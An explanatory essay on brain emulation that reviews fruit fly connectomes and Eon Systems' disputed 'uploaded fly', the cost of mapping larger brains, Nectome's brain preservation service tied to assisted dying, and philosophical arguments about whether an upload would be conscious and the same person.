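The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a finished map of its whole brain. In 2020 researchers published a map of half of a female's brain, with 25,000 neurons. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium of scientists and volunteers, published a map of an entire female brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses.

Those maps stopped at the neck, so they left out the fly's nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord and contains the neurons that control the legs and wings. Bates, Phelps and colleagues mapped a female's brain and cord together, with about 160,000 neurons, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026). Berg, Beckett and colleagues did the same for a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published in *Cell* in September 2026. The male map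 has about 166,700 neurons and is the largest whole-brain map to date.

The map is not quite "complete". Berg and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that they proofread essentially every traceable neuron, but many of the fine twigs that receive signals remain unattached to any neuron. Software detected 312 million receiving sites, but only 40.1% of these connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. That works out to 125 million connections, which is presumably the source of Google's figure. In the female brain-and-cord map, both cells are identified for 18% of synapses.

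These gaps matter less for strong connections than for weak ones. Suppose the software misses 60% of synapses at random. It would still find about eight of the 20 synapses between a strongly connected pair of neurons, but a pair with a single synapse would have a 60% chance of looking unconnected. The software also reports synapses that don't exist. In the male map, about 18% of the synapses it reports aren't real, and it misses about 19% of the real ones.

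The maps are also evidence of how much two brains of the same species have in common. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in earlier fly maps, which supports the idea that much of an emulation could be generic, at least for flies. But small differences can have large effects. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), just under 5% of the neurons in the male's brain are absent or take a different form in females, mostly in regions that handle decisions and control behaviour.

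### The fly that Eon Systems says it uploaded

Philip Shiu and others turned the FlyWire map into a working model, published in *Nature* in 2024. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses the map shows between the two neurons. Whether it excites or inhibits is based on software that predicts which chemical the first neuron releases. The researchers then switched on chosen sensory neurons in the model and watched which others responded. When they activated neurons that detect sugar or water, the model accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which a fly needs to begin feeding, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Futurism.

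It's surprising that the model works at all, since a small error in one neuron's threshold can greatly change its firing. It probably works because feeding and grooming are innate behaviours with fairly direct pathways from sensation to movement, and because predicting which neurons respond is easier than predicting exactly how they fire. The model would be much less likely to succeed with behaviour that depends on an individual fly's experience.

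In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), who runs the company, called the result "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Andregg reported "91% behavior accuracy" but didn't explain how it was measured. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, a repost of the company's announcement, gives 95% for the earlier model, which had no body. Neither figure is much evidence of how well the embodied fly matches a living one.

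Two days later the company published a more careful account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The demonstration works as a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae or a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that would normally carry commands from the brain. Two of these, for example, control steering, and another controls forward speed.
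4. Separate software turns these readings into movements of the body's 87 joints, and the new position determines what the fly senses next.

The software in the last step learned to walk by imitating recordings of real flies. The brain model therefore influences whether and where the fly walks, but doesn't compute the leg movements. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each brain signal affects the body. A second published model supplies the fly's vision, but Eon calls its effect "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

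Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that walking and grooming were routines built into the body model, and that the connectome only acted as a switch for them. A body model with walking built in can make almost any input look like behaviour, including the output of a random number generator. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, wants developers to show that the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and that an "upload" carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual.

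Eon had already conceded most of the facts in its technical account, which this critique cites. Eon wrote that the work combines existing models, that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. It defended the simplified body with an analogy to a car, whose path you can largely predict from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

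The analogy is partly right, because a real fly's brain doesn't plan every step either. Bates and colleagues find that a fly's movements depend heavily on local loops, in which sensory neurons in a body part influence the muscles of that same part, and that brain regions for learning and navigation supervise these loops. But the real brain sends its commands through about 1,300 neurons, while Eon used only a handful. Eon also replaced the local loops, which are part of the real fly's nervous system, with software trained on the behaviour of other flies. The new maps of the brain and nerve cord could let someone replace that software with the actual wiring, which Eon lists as a useful next step.

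Scrambling the connections in the brain model, while leaving the body and the virtual world unchanged, would be a fairly simple way to settle part of the argument. If the fly still found its food, the wiring would have contributed little to the performance. Eon's account doesn't report such a test.

The brain model alone could reasonably be called a minimal emulation. It uses a real connectome, covers nearly the whole brain and produces spikes, although it makes few distinctions between types of neuron. Calling it an "upload" is much harder to justify because, although the wiring came from one particular fly, Eon hasn't shown that the model retains anything that fly had learned.

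Shiu was on the team that built the embodied fly, owns shares in Eon, and co-wrote the Zanichelli report, which discloses the shareholding.

### Fly brains that play video games

Within a week of the male fruit fly map's publication in September 2026, people were using it to play video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers got the map to run *Doom*, and that a model of its neurons can also play *Super Mario 64*. BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project* reports that people online are using the data to "train" simulated fly brains to play.

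These programs show that the map is public and that hobbyists can afford to run models of this size. They provide very little evidence about whether the models behave like flies. A fly has no neurons for playing *Doom*, so a programmer has to decide which neurons receive the picture and which trigger the button presses.

The training makes the results even harder to interpret. If it changes the strengths of the connections, the network that plays the game is no longer the one in the map. If it changes only the link between the neurons and the buttons, the fly's particular wiring may not matter, because engineers have long known that a large network with fixed, random connections can be useful in this way. Comparing the results with those from a scrambled version of the map would again be informative. Google's viewer, Neuroglancer, also lets people explore the connectome in a web browser,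 but it displays the anatomy without simulating a brain.

### Mice and humans

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. Recordings of a million neurons cover a little over 1% of its brain, and all of those neurons are near the surface, in the cortex. The largest dense map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

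Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that current projects were aiming to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. A year later, Januszewski and Jain still described mapping a portion of the mouse brain as future work. Researchers have built detailed models of pieces of mouse cortex, but they generally had to infer the connections statistically, so these models don't meet the minimum criteria for an emulation.

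The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's. Researchers can record single human neurons only in clinical settings, such as when a patient already needs electrodes for medical reasons, and only in very small regions. They have mapped only one cubic millimetre of the human brain, a piece of temporal cortex that makes up 0.00007% of the whole. People had fully proofread 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it by the time of the 2025 report. Human-sized simulations, like the one by Lu and others, mainly test whether computers can run a model that large. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain wrote that modelling all 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach".

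### What a map of a larger brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. Proofreading times for the newest maps indicate how much of this is human labour. The male fly took an estimated 44 person-years, the female brain and cord took 38.6, and the zebrafish team expects to need about 35. At 2,000 working hours a year, each comes to about half an hour per neuron, which is consistent with a total cost of around $100.

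The table extends these rates to other brains by assuming that every neuron takes the same effort. This underestimates the effort for the mouse and human, since mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

| Animal | Neurons | Proofreading at 30 minutes per neuron | Cost at $100 per neuron | Raw images at 10 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 150 hours | $30,000 | 4–12 terabytes |
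| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 25 person-years | $10 million | 160 terabytes |
| Fruit fly (brain only) | 140,000 | 35 person-years | $14 million | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 17,500 person-years | $7 billion | about 1 exabyte |
| Human | 86 billion | 21.5 million person-years | $8.6 trillion | 2–2.8 zettabytes |

The mouse and human storage figures in the table come from the full Zanichelli report. The website version gives half as much, about 0.5 exabytes for a mouse and 1 to 1.4 zettabytes for a human. The difference probably comes from the number of bytes assigned to each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. A cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ voxels at this resolution, so a human brain of 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres has 1 to $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ of them. Storing one byte per voxel gives the website's figure, and storing two gives the full report's. Compression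 makes a bigger difference, having reduced some datasets by a factor of up to 128. At that rate, even the largest human estimate would shrink to about 22 exabytes.

Imaging would be slow too. The male fly project ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres. At that pace, imaging a mouse brain would take about 5,800 years. Other microscopes are faster, and a mouse project would use more than seven, but the calculation gives an idea of how much the equipment has to improve.

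AI could greatly reduce these costs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing software has cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more, so that proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain costs about as much as imaging it. Another approach, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show fine detail. Researchers can combine it with molecular barcodes, which label each neuron so that software can match up its broken pieces.

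### The step that now holds the field back

The most visible obstacle to emulating a mouse or human brain is that nobody can afford to map the whole brain. This is mainly a problem of money and engineering. Preserved tissue doesn't change, so researchers can add microscopes, take decades, or re-image a section that came out badly. If AI made proofreading the map almost free, the largest labor cost would disappear.

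Recording a living brain doesn't scale in the same way. Light scatters in deep tissue, electrodes damage what they pass through, and the animal has to survive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-neuron recordings of entire mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and they cite an argument that physical limits may cap the number of neurons anyone can record at once. They conclude that researchers will have to infer how a large brain's neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably, even for the worm.

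The field's main bottleneck is probably working out a brain's activity from its structure, and a faster microscope would help with that only indirectly. The plan to learn the rules for doing this in small animals first depends on those rules carrying over from one species to another. It also needs datasets that combine wiring, activity and molecular labels from a single animal, and each of the two new zebrafish datasets has only part of this. Fish1 has the labels but not the activity, while Fish Fire&Wire has the activity from a different fish.

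## Brain preservation and the contracts already on offer

No company in 2026 can upload a dying person, but several will store the person's brain in case uploading becomes possible later. The newest of these services is from Nectome, a company near Portland, Oregon. Its customers pay money for storage, so they aren't yet trading their minds for computing power. But a future scanner would need a preserved brain, and the agreements people sign now may determine who holds that brain when the scanner exists.

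### Fixing a brain in place

Cryonics companies have traditionally replaced the blood with a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, and stored the body or head in liquid nitrogen. Song and Dever explain in *Brain Freeze* that, as a rule of thumb, each drop of 10°C halves the speed of chemical reactions. But the antifreeze pulls water out of neurons and crushes them. Neuroscientists could preserve fine structure very well with chemicals called aldehydes, but they had no way to keep a whole brain in that condition for a century.

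Aurelia Song, Nectome's founder, and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy combined the two approaches in 2015. Their method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, has four steps:

1. **Washout.** The team connects tubes to arteries at the heart and flushes out the blood, which could otherwise block the brain's small vessels. An injection of blood thinner before death helps to keep them open.
2. **Fixation.** The team pumps in an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde. It forms chemical bridges, or crosslinks, between neighbouring proteins and turns the tissue into a kind of gel.
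3. **Cryoprotectant.** The team adds antifreeze gradually, over several hours. The blood-brain barrier keeps many chemicals out of the brain, and getting the antifreeze past it was the hardest part to work out.
4. **Cold storage.** The original version cooled the brain until it became a glass, at around −135°C. Nectome now plans to use industrial freezers at about −32°C, where the antifreeze prevents ice and the tissue is in no danger of cracking.

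The second step rules out ordinary biological revival with present means, because living cells need proteins that can move and change shape, and crosslinks hold them still. Nobody knows how to remove the crosslinks throughout a brain and restart it. Researchers have had some success with unfixed frozen tissue, and Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) mentions mouse brain tissue that recovered electrical activity. Nectome's clients give up that route in exchange for better-preserved brain structure. They would have to wait for uploading, or for a hypothetical technology that could repair a body molecule by molecule.

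Fixation may also keep information that current scanners can't read. In *Less Dead* (2026), Song says fixation holds almost every protein, lipid and nucleic acid in place. This would help with details missing from a wiring map, such as a neuron's ion channels, if someone later invents a way to measure them across a whole brain. But the crosslinks alter the molecules they bind. A 2024 review, *Structural brain preservation*, describes aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation as the only technique shown to preserve a mammal's connectome in a form that should last at least 100 years.

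### The pig study and its time limit

The method won a prize for preserving a pig brain in 2018. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the winner had to preserve synaptic connections throughout the brain in a way compatible with centuries of storage. Song's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026) describes unusually strict checks. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who runs the Foundation, watched Song work for three days, put tamper-proof stickers on the samples, and later imaged randomly chosen pieces.

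But the prize-winning procedure has to begin before death, and end-of-life laws don't allow that for people. Song spent another nine years adapting it to start after the heart stops.

Song, LaVergne and Wróbel published the result as a preprint in March 2026. In the abstract, which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, they report that the protocol produces "connectomically traceable whole brains", meaning that each connection could be traced back to its neurons. They also report that the washout must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, the "perfusability window", for the fluids to reach the whole brain.

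The figure is based on very few animals. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the pig study, one pig's brain was preserved well after 13.8 minutes without circulation, but preservation failed in two others after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. The limit could therefore be anywhere between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, even if all pigs were alike. Nectome uses a stricter limit of 12 minutes for people, based on experiments on rats.

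There may be no sharp limit. Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies in which researchers stopped blood flow to the brain and then tried to restore it or pump in another fluid. In experiments that traced the flow with carbon particles, fluid reached anywhere from about 5% to 90% of the brain after a 15-minute interruption. Nobody has replicated a protocol that reliably reaches nearly all of nearly every brain after any delay. Kalfus and colleagues all work for organizations that offer brain preservation, two of them for Nectome, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate this uncertainty.

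In the well-preserved pig tissue, electron microscopy showed intact membranes and clear synapses, and the team could trace neurons through three-dimensional images. But Kalfus and colleagues note that the study also found damage in the white matter, especially in border zones between the areas that different arteries supply. White matter consists largely of the long axons that connect distant parts of the brain, so a damaged patch could break many connections between well-preserved regions. The microscopy covers only samples, because nobody can yet image an entire pig brain at this resolution.

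The evidence on storage time is also indirect. The preprint projects that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1% over roughly 6,000 years at about −35°C. Song kept half of a rat's brain at 60°C for 12 hours, and it looked almost the same as the half kept cold. If reaction speed halves with every 10°C of cooling, those 12 hours correspond to $12 \times 2^{9.2} \approx 7{,}000$ hours at −32°C, or about ten months. Some reactions slow down much more steeply, so the brain might well last for millennia, but the heat test alone is evidence for a far shorter time.

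The human evidence is worse. Song's best-preserved human brain came from a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS, who had donated his body to research. The team began preserving it about 90 minutes after his medically assisted death. Some regions received no preservative fluid, and Hayworth judged that the connections between neurons couldn't be traced even in a sample the fluid had reached well.

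### Dying by appointment

The 12-minute limit leaves Nectome too little time to respond to a call from a hospital, so it accepts only people who arrange to die with medical help near its surgical team. Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to people with less than six months to live, including people from other states and countries, but patients must take the drugs themselves.

The fullest outside account of the service is *Nectome*, an April 2026 essay by Harms, an AI alignment researcher who visited the company, wants it to succeed and bought two of its discount cards. Two doctors must agree on the client's prognosis, and the client must repeat the request at least 15 days after first making it. The client then spends up to two nights with family at a house in Oregon. After drinking the lethal drugs, the client falls asleep within minutes and dies perhaps 50 minutes later. Once a nurse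 has pronounced death, Nectome's staff move the body to the next room and begin surgery. The fixed body keeps at room temperature long enough for an open-casket funeral, and then goes into the freezer.

Song has completed the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes. If surgery on a human takes no longer, that leaves seven and a half minutes to confirm the death and move the body. However, dying from swallowed drugs can take hours, and the brain may run short of oxygen before the heart stops. The pigs in the study were young and healthy, and as far as Harms knows, they didn't die this way. Harms estimates a 45% probability that full perfusion will be impossible in at least a quarter of real cases.

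Nectome had not carried out the procedure on a human client when Harms wrote. Its first commercial order was for a pet dog. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) suggests that ethics-board notices or state filings would be the clearest sign of a move to patients. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a first human client.

### What customers pay

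The list price is $250,000. Until the end of April 2026, Nectome sold preservations in advance for $100,000, as well as a $20,000 discount card. The card takes 10% off the list price immediately and another 9 percentage points each year, so preservation is free after ten years. If the list price stays the same, someone who uses the card after $n$ years pays a total of

$$20{,}000 + 250{,}000\,(0.90 - 0.09n) \text{ dollars.}$$

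A buyer who needs preservation immediately pays $245,000 and saves almost nothing. The card becomes cheaper than the $100,000 offer only in the seventh year. Both products are transferable, so a customer can buy one without deciding who will use it.

The card is risky for Nectome too. Harms estimates that each preservation costs the company about $80,000, with $50,000 going to the procedure and $30,000 to fund storage. That leaves a good margin on the $100,000 offer, but a card redeemed after ten years has brought in only $20,000, and Nectome would have to earn about 15% a year on that money to cover the cost. Harms thinks the company may well lose money on the cards, and sees them mainly as a way to raise cash and show investors that there is demand.

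Other providers charge less or accept people whose deaths nobody planned. The table uses the prices and client numbers that Harms gives.

| Provider | Price | Method | Unplanned deaths | People preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectome | $250,000 | Fixation and antifreeze, whole body | Not accepted | None as of April 2026 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | $36,000–$59,000 | Fixation, brain removed | Accepted, even days after death | 21 |
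| Alcor | $200,000, or $80,000 for the head | Antifreeze and liquid nitrogen | Emergency team included | About 250 |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 | Antifreeze and liquid nitrogen | No emergency team included | About 250 |

Harms also writes that people can pay very little if they donate their bodies to Nectome's experiments. Most of these would presumably be tests of preservation, but if someone develops an experimental revival technique, Harms writes, the company will need people who have agreed to try it first. This is probably the closest thing to trading one's mind for a service that people can discuss with a company today, since the volunteer gets preservation and the researchers may get a brain on which to attempt the first revival.

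### Who controls the remains

Clients sign over the rights to their bodies, effective at legal death. Nectome plans to pass long-term control to a separate non-profit, which would invest about 100 times the annual storage cost for each client and pay for the freezer from the returns. The details of this non-profit were still unsettled in April 2026.

Song lists two choices as the most important ones clients make before they die. The first is what should happen if Nectome is about to lose custody of the body, for example after a change of government. The client can ask for cremation, or for the body to stay preserved even if the company has to hand it to someone else. The second is which methods of revival to allow. The client could refuse destructive uploading, allow it only after 100 years if there is no alternative, or wait until 1,000 people have tried it and liked it.

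The client sets the rules for revival, but whoever holds the body has to interpret them and decide when the conditions are met. If the 1,000 uploads depend on the company that asks them, it could be hard to judge whether they "liked it". Neither Song nor Harms mentions how many copies a host may start, whether the copies may be put to work, or who may alter them. Clauses 3 and 4 of the example contract cover these questions, and a careful client would want to add instructions about them. In the comments on Song's *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive*, one reader worried about strangers in the distant future having "a copy-able version of my consciousness".

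The company could easily fail before any of this matters. Harms guesses that Nectome began 2026 with about $750,000 and was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year, so its money would last seven to nine months without new income. People who had only bought a discount card could lose their money. Preserved clients' bodies would go to whoever their agreements named, perhaps their families or another cryonics organization. Some clients might choose a tomb in Arctic permafrost. Fixed tissue is safer in a bankruptcy than tissue in liquid nitrogen, because a few weeks without refrigeration probably wouldn't ruin it.

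### What has changed since 2018

Nectome first sought customers in 2018, when it invited people to join a waiting list for a refundable deposit of $10,000. Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, signed up. *MIT Technology Review* called the company's service "100 percent fatal" in a headline. A few weeks later, the MIT Media Lab cut ties with Nectome and said that neuroscientists didn't know whether any method could preserve all the kinds of molecules involved in memory.

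The headline fairly described the procedure at the time, which had to start while the client was alive. The new version begins after legal death, and a doctor outside Nectome prescribes the drugs. The company also no longer presents itself as an uploading business, and says it is "agnostic" about how anyone might revive its clients. The Media Lab's objection has held up better. Song has much more evidence that structure survives, but scientists still haven't read a memory out of a preserved brain or shown that an emulation built from one remembers anything.

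### Whether the hope is reasonable

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, who ran the survey of neuroscientists, also surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025. McKenzie works for a brain preservation organization. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the survey's results. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% probability that preservation under ideal conditions could retain enough information for a possible future recovery. Of the physicians, 27.9% found the concept somewhat or very plausible, and 47.0% found it somewhat or very implausible.

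Song says that, according to current theories of neuroscience, the method keeps enough information to restore a person. The neuroscientists were much less confident, with a median estimate of 41% for decoding even some memories from a preserved brain. If the physicians' median is right, customers at the list price pay about $980,000 for each brain that keeps the necessary information. That figure doesn't account for the risk of a botched procedure, a bankrupt company, or a future in which nobody develops revival or cares to use it.

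Supporters answer that burial and cremation offer no chance. This is a decent argument for someone with money to spare, if the company is honest about the odds. Song states plainly that nobody can yet revive a preserved person. It is less honest to tell a dying person that the method "does work" when experts are this divided.

A related objection is that customers can't check what they have bought. Song proposes testing structure instead of revival, by asking whether outside experts can trace the connections. In 2015, Hayworth similarly wished that cryonics companies would stop selling until they had proved their methods in animals. Nectome meets that standard better than its competitors and has sought outside scrutiny. In one test, Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund watched Song preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped, picked the samples with a random number generator,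 and had a laboratory in Berkeley image them. Critch was satisfied and recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome received.

Preservation that works in a rat can still fail in a client, because the fluids can reach one patch of brain and miss the next. A contract could require a whole-brain scan for gross failures, a few tiny tissue samples, and a report to the family from an independent laboratory. German and colleagues took such a sample, less than a millimetre wide, from the brain of a woman in her early fifties with ALS. She had chosen preservation at a German university hospital, which offered it as a form of brain donation. She died by assisted suicide, which German law treats as a non-natural death that the police must review, so the team couldn't remove her brain until 20 hours later. The sample still showed synapses, but the surrounding tissue was full of holes.

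### Pressure to die early

Making assisted death a condition of preservation creates a reason to die sooner. People with a disease that is destroying their brain have an added reason not to wait, because it may also be destroying what they want to preserve. German and colleagues worry that vulnerable people might give up good months of life, and that the prospect of preservation could add to economic or social pressure.

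They also present an opposing argument. If a competent adult may choose a death after which the brain decays, it's hard to see why they may not choose one after which someone preserves it. This seems right for patients who would have chosen assisted dying anyway. The argument is weaker for a patient who wants to live but brings death forward because they overestimate the odds of success.

In the 2025 survey, 70.7% of physicians supported prescribing blood thinners before death to improve preservation, and 11.7% opposed it. The drugs do nothing for the patient's symptoms and increase the risk of bleeding, so prescribing them makes sense only if preservation itself counts as a benefit to the patient.

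Nectome interviews clients to check that they understand the plan and can consent. Doctors outside the company decide whether clients qualify for the drugs. But the company may give clients a list of doctors who are comfortable with its work, and Harms suggests that seriously ill people could "shop around for pessimistic doctors". A relative can own the preservation and may have paid $100,000 for it.

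German and colleagues suggest that doctors approve an assisted death before anyone asks for consent to organ donation, and that separate teams handle the two decisions. Nectome could use separate teams, but it couldn't easily wait for that approval before asking for consent to preservation, because it sells preservations years in advance and its clients have to plan their deaths around the procedure.

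## Whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be you

The dying customer in the example contract will wake up after the scan only if the upload is conscious and is the customer. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) treats these as separate questions, because an upload could be conscious and still be somebody else. You would still be dead if someone killed you and spared a twin who matched you molecule for molecule and had exactly the same kinds of experience.

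The customer's family couldn't tell whether the company had switched on a machine without experiences, a new person with the customer's memories, or the customer, because all three would say the same things.

### The gradual replacement argument

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. When you stub your toe, signals travel up your leg and you pull your foot back, but it also hurts. Chalmers argues that even complete knowledge of a system's physical structure wouldn't reveal whether it feels pain, and nobody has a "consciousness meter" to check. Nobody knows how a computer could produce experiences or how neurons do, so Chalmers sees no reason in this to favour neurons.

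Chalmers leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect each other and not on what they consist of. The main argument for it imagines an operation much like Moravec's, in which a surgeon swaps a patient's brain for computer parts piece by piece. It has seven steps:

1. A computer component can do exactly what each part of a brain does, giving the same outputs for the same inputs.
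2. If a surgeon swaps in such components one at a time, the patient behaves as before, and says the same things about their own experiences.
3. During the operation, the patient's consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or remain.
4. It doesn't vanish suddenly, because then a single neuron, or a piece of one, would make the difference between full consciousness and none.
5. It doesn't fade, because then a patient would at some stage see only in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.
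6. So it remains, and the patient is still conscious when no brain tissue is left.
7. Any other system with the same causal organization is conscious too, including an upload that somebody made from a scan.

The example contract depends on the last step, because the company scans the brain all at once. Chalmers compares consciousness to being a computer. Being a computer depends only on organization, so a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

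Chalmers makes a related argument using a button like the one Moravec's patient presses to switch between tissue and program. If the two produced different experiences, pressing the button repeatedly would change the patient's experience of red to something else and back without the patient noticing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that an upload would probably have the same experiences as the original.

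Some versions of the replacement argument are weaker than Chalmers's. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which rejects the argument, presents it as an induction in which replacing one neuron makes no difference, so replacing all of them makes none. The same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains you remove. Chalmers's version avoids this problem because it depends on what the patient would be like halfway through the replacement.

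Critics most often need to deny step 5. People can be wrong about their own experience, as when some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. But those patients also walk into furniture, and their mistake comes from damage that changes how the brain works, whereas Chalmers's patient has no such damage.

However, the patient's reports aren't evidence for step 5, because step 2 guarantees that the patient will say "nothing has changed" whether or not anything has. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease who has an electronic assistant that supplies every name they forget. If the assistant were good enough and the person didn't know about it, they would never find out that their mind was shrinking. So step 5 depends on a judgement about what is plausible. Chalmers accepts that fading is logically possible, but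 thinks few people would believe in it once they had friends with partly artificial brains.

### Views that reject the argument

The philosopher John Searle's best-known objection is the Chinese Room. Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with an enormous rule book, receiving Chinese characters and sending back whichever characters the book prescribes. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand any Chinese. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that the thought experiment is new in having the reader take the computer's place and carry out the program. If Searle is right that running a program is never enough for understanding, step 5 is false, and the patient's mind could fade away while the program kept producing speech.

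The obvious reply is that the rule book only simulates a Chinese speaker, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, whereas an upload would reproduce the causes inside the speaker's brain. Searle could answer that someone might also work through the equations for each neuron by hand, and it would be just as hard to see how this produced understanding. This is fair, but it's equally hard to see how real neurons produce it.

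Searle's supporters sometimes argue that simulating a thing doesn't produce the thing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts this for a static description of a brain, or for a device that merely plays back a recording of its activity, but denies that it is a general argument against machines that physically have the right causal organization. The paper leaves open whether consciousness is computational, and whether ordinary digital computers could have the organization that human consciousness would need.

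Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a more specific reason for doubt. Roughly, the theory measures consciousness by how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. This depends on the hardware, not the program. An ordinary processor handles a few simulated neurons at a time, using circuits that are nothing like a brain's wiring. So on this theory, even a perfect emulation running on ordinary processors would have almost no consciousness.

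The theory also distinguishes between two versions of the operation that Chalmers treats alike. If the surgeon replaces each neuron with a silicon circuit connected in the same way, the patient's consciousness might survive. If the surgeon instead leaves radio links in the skull and moves the processing to a data centre, consciousness would shrink or break up, perhaps abruptly, while the patient behaved normally. Step 4 or step 5 would then be false, and so would step 7, because two systems could have the same functional organization but differ in consciousness.

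Integrated information theory is controversial, partly because it implies that some very simple grids of logic gates would be conscious. But according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), some people who plan for revival expect that an upload might need "neuromorphic" hardware, meaning chips with a brain-like design. The example contract doesn't mention hardware, although hardware could matter more than anything else if the theory is right.

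Other critics tie experience to life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, while acknowledging that researchers don't agree on what is minimally sufficient for consciousness. A commentary, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, describes him as open to artificial consciousness in systems that are "in some relevant sense alive".

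Someone who holds such a view could deny step 1. A living neuron feeds itself, repairs itself and changes shape, and perhaps no chip can reproduce all the effects this has on neighbouring neurons. Or they could accept that such a chip is possible and deny step 5, because the patient would have less and less living tissue to support experience. In *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, David Lawrence replies that the body is a "conduit" for the mind. A wire made of a different alloy has a different resistance, but the signal still arrives. This comparison works only if experience is like the signal rather than the wire, which is what the two sides disagree about.

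Step 1 could also fail if brains do something that no computer can. Computational functionalism is the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates the claims behind this view and notes that people can dispute each one independently. One claim is that a computer could in principle compute whatever the brain does.

Even if every step is true, the replacement argument covers only perfect duplicates. A company could meet the minimum criteria for an emulation with very simple model neurons, but these would not do what step 1 describes. An upload made this way might still be conscious, but the argument wouldn't show that it is.

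Asking an upload whether it is conscious or is still the same person won't help much. One practitioner surveyed for *Practitioner forecasts* said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would go on expressing enthusiasm, "by definition of faithful emulation". This is a problem for Song's suggestion that clients leave instructions to wait until 1,000 people have tried uploading and liked it. A thousand uploads saying they liked it would be good evidence that the copying was accurate, but much weaker evidence that the uploads were conscious and almost no evidence that the original people had survived.

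### What it takes to be the same person

Suppose from here on that uploads are conscious. Whether the customer survives then depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

On the bodily view, you survive only if your brain or living body does. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a machine scans your body on Earth, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on Mars. Most of the students and friends Walker asked informally wouldn't step in, and they usually said it would be suicide, so they seem to believe something like the bodily view.

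On the psychological view, you continue to exist if someone later has your memories, beliefs and character because you had them. Olson explains that the upload would then be you, because its mental states would come from yours in much the same way that your mental states today come from yesterday's. But a company can start two uploads, and they can't both be you, because they aren't identical to each other. Many philosophers therefore add a rule against branching, under which you survive only if exactly one later being continues you in this way.

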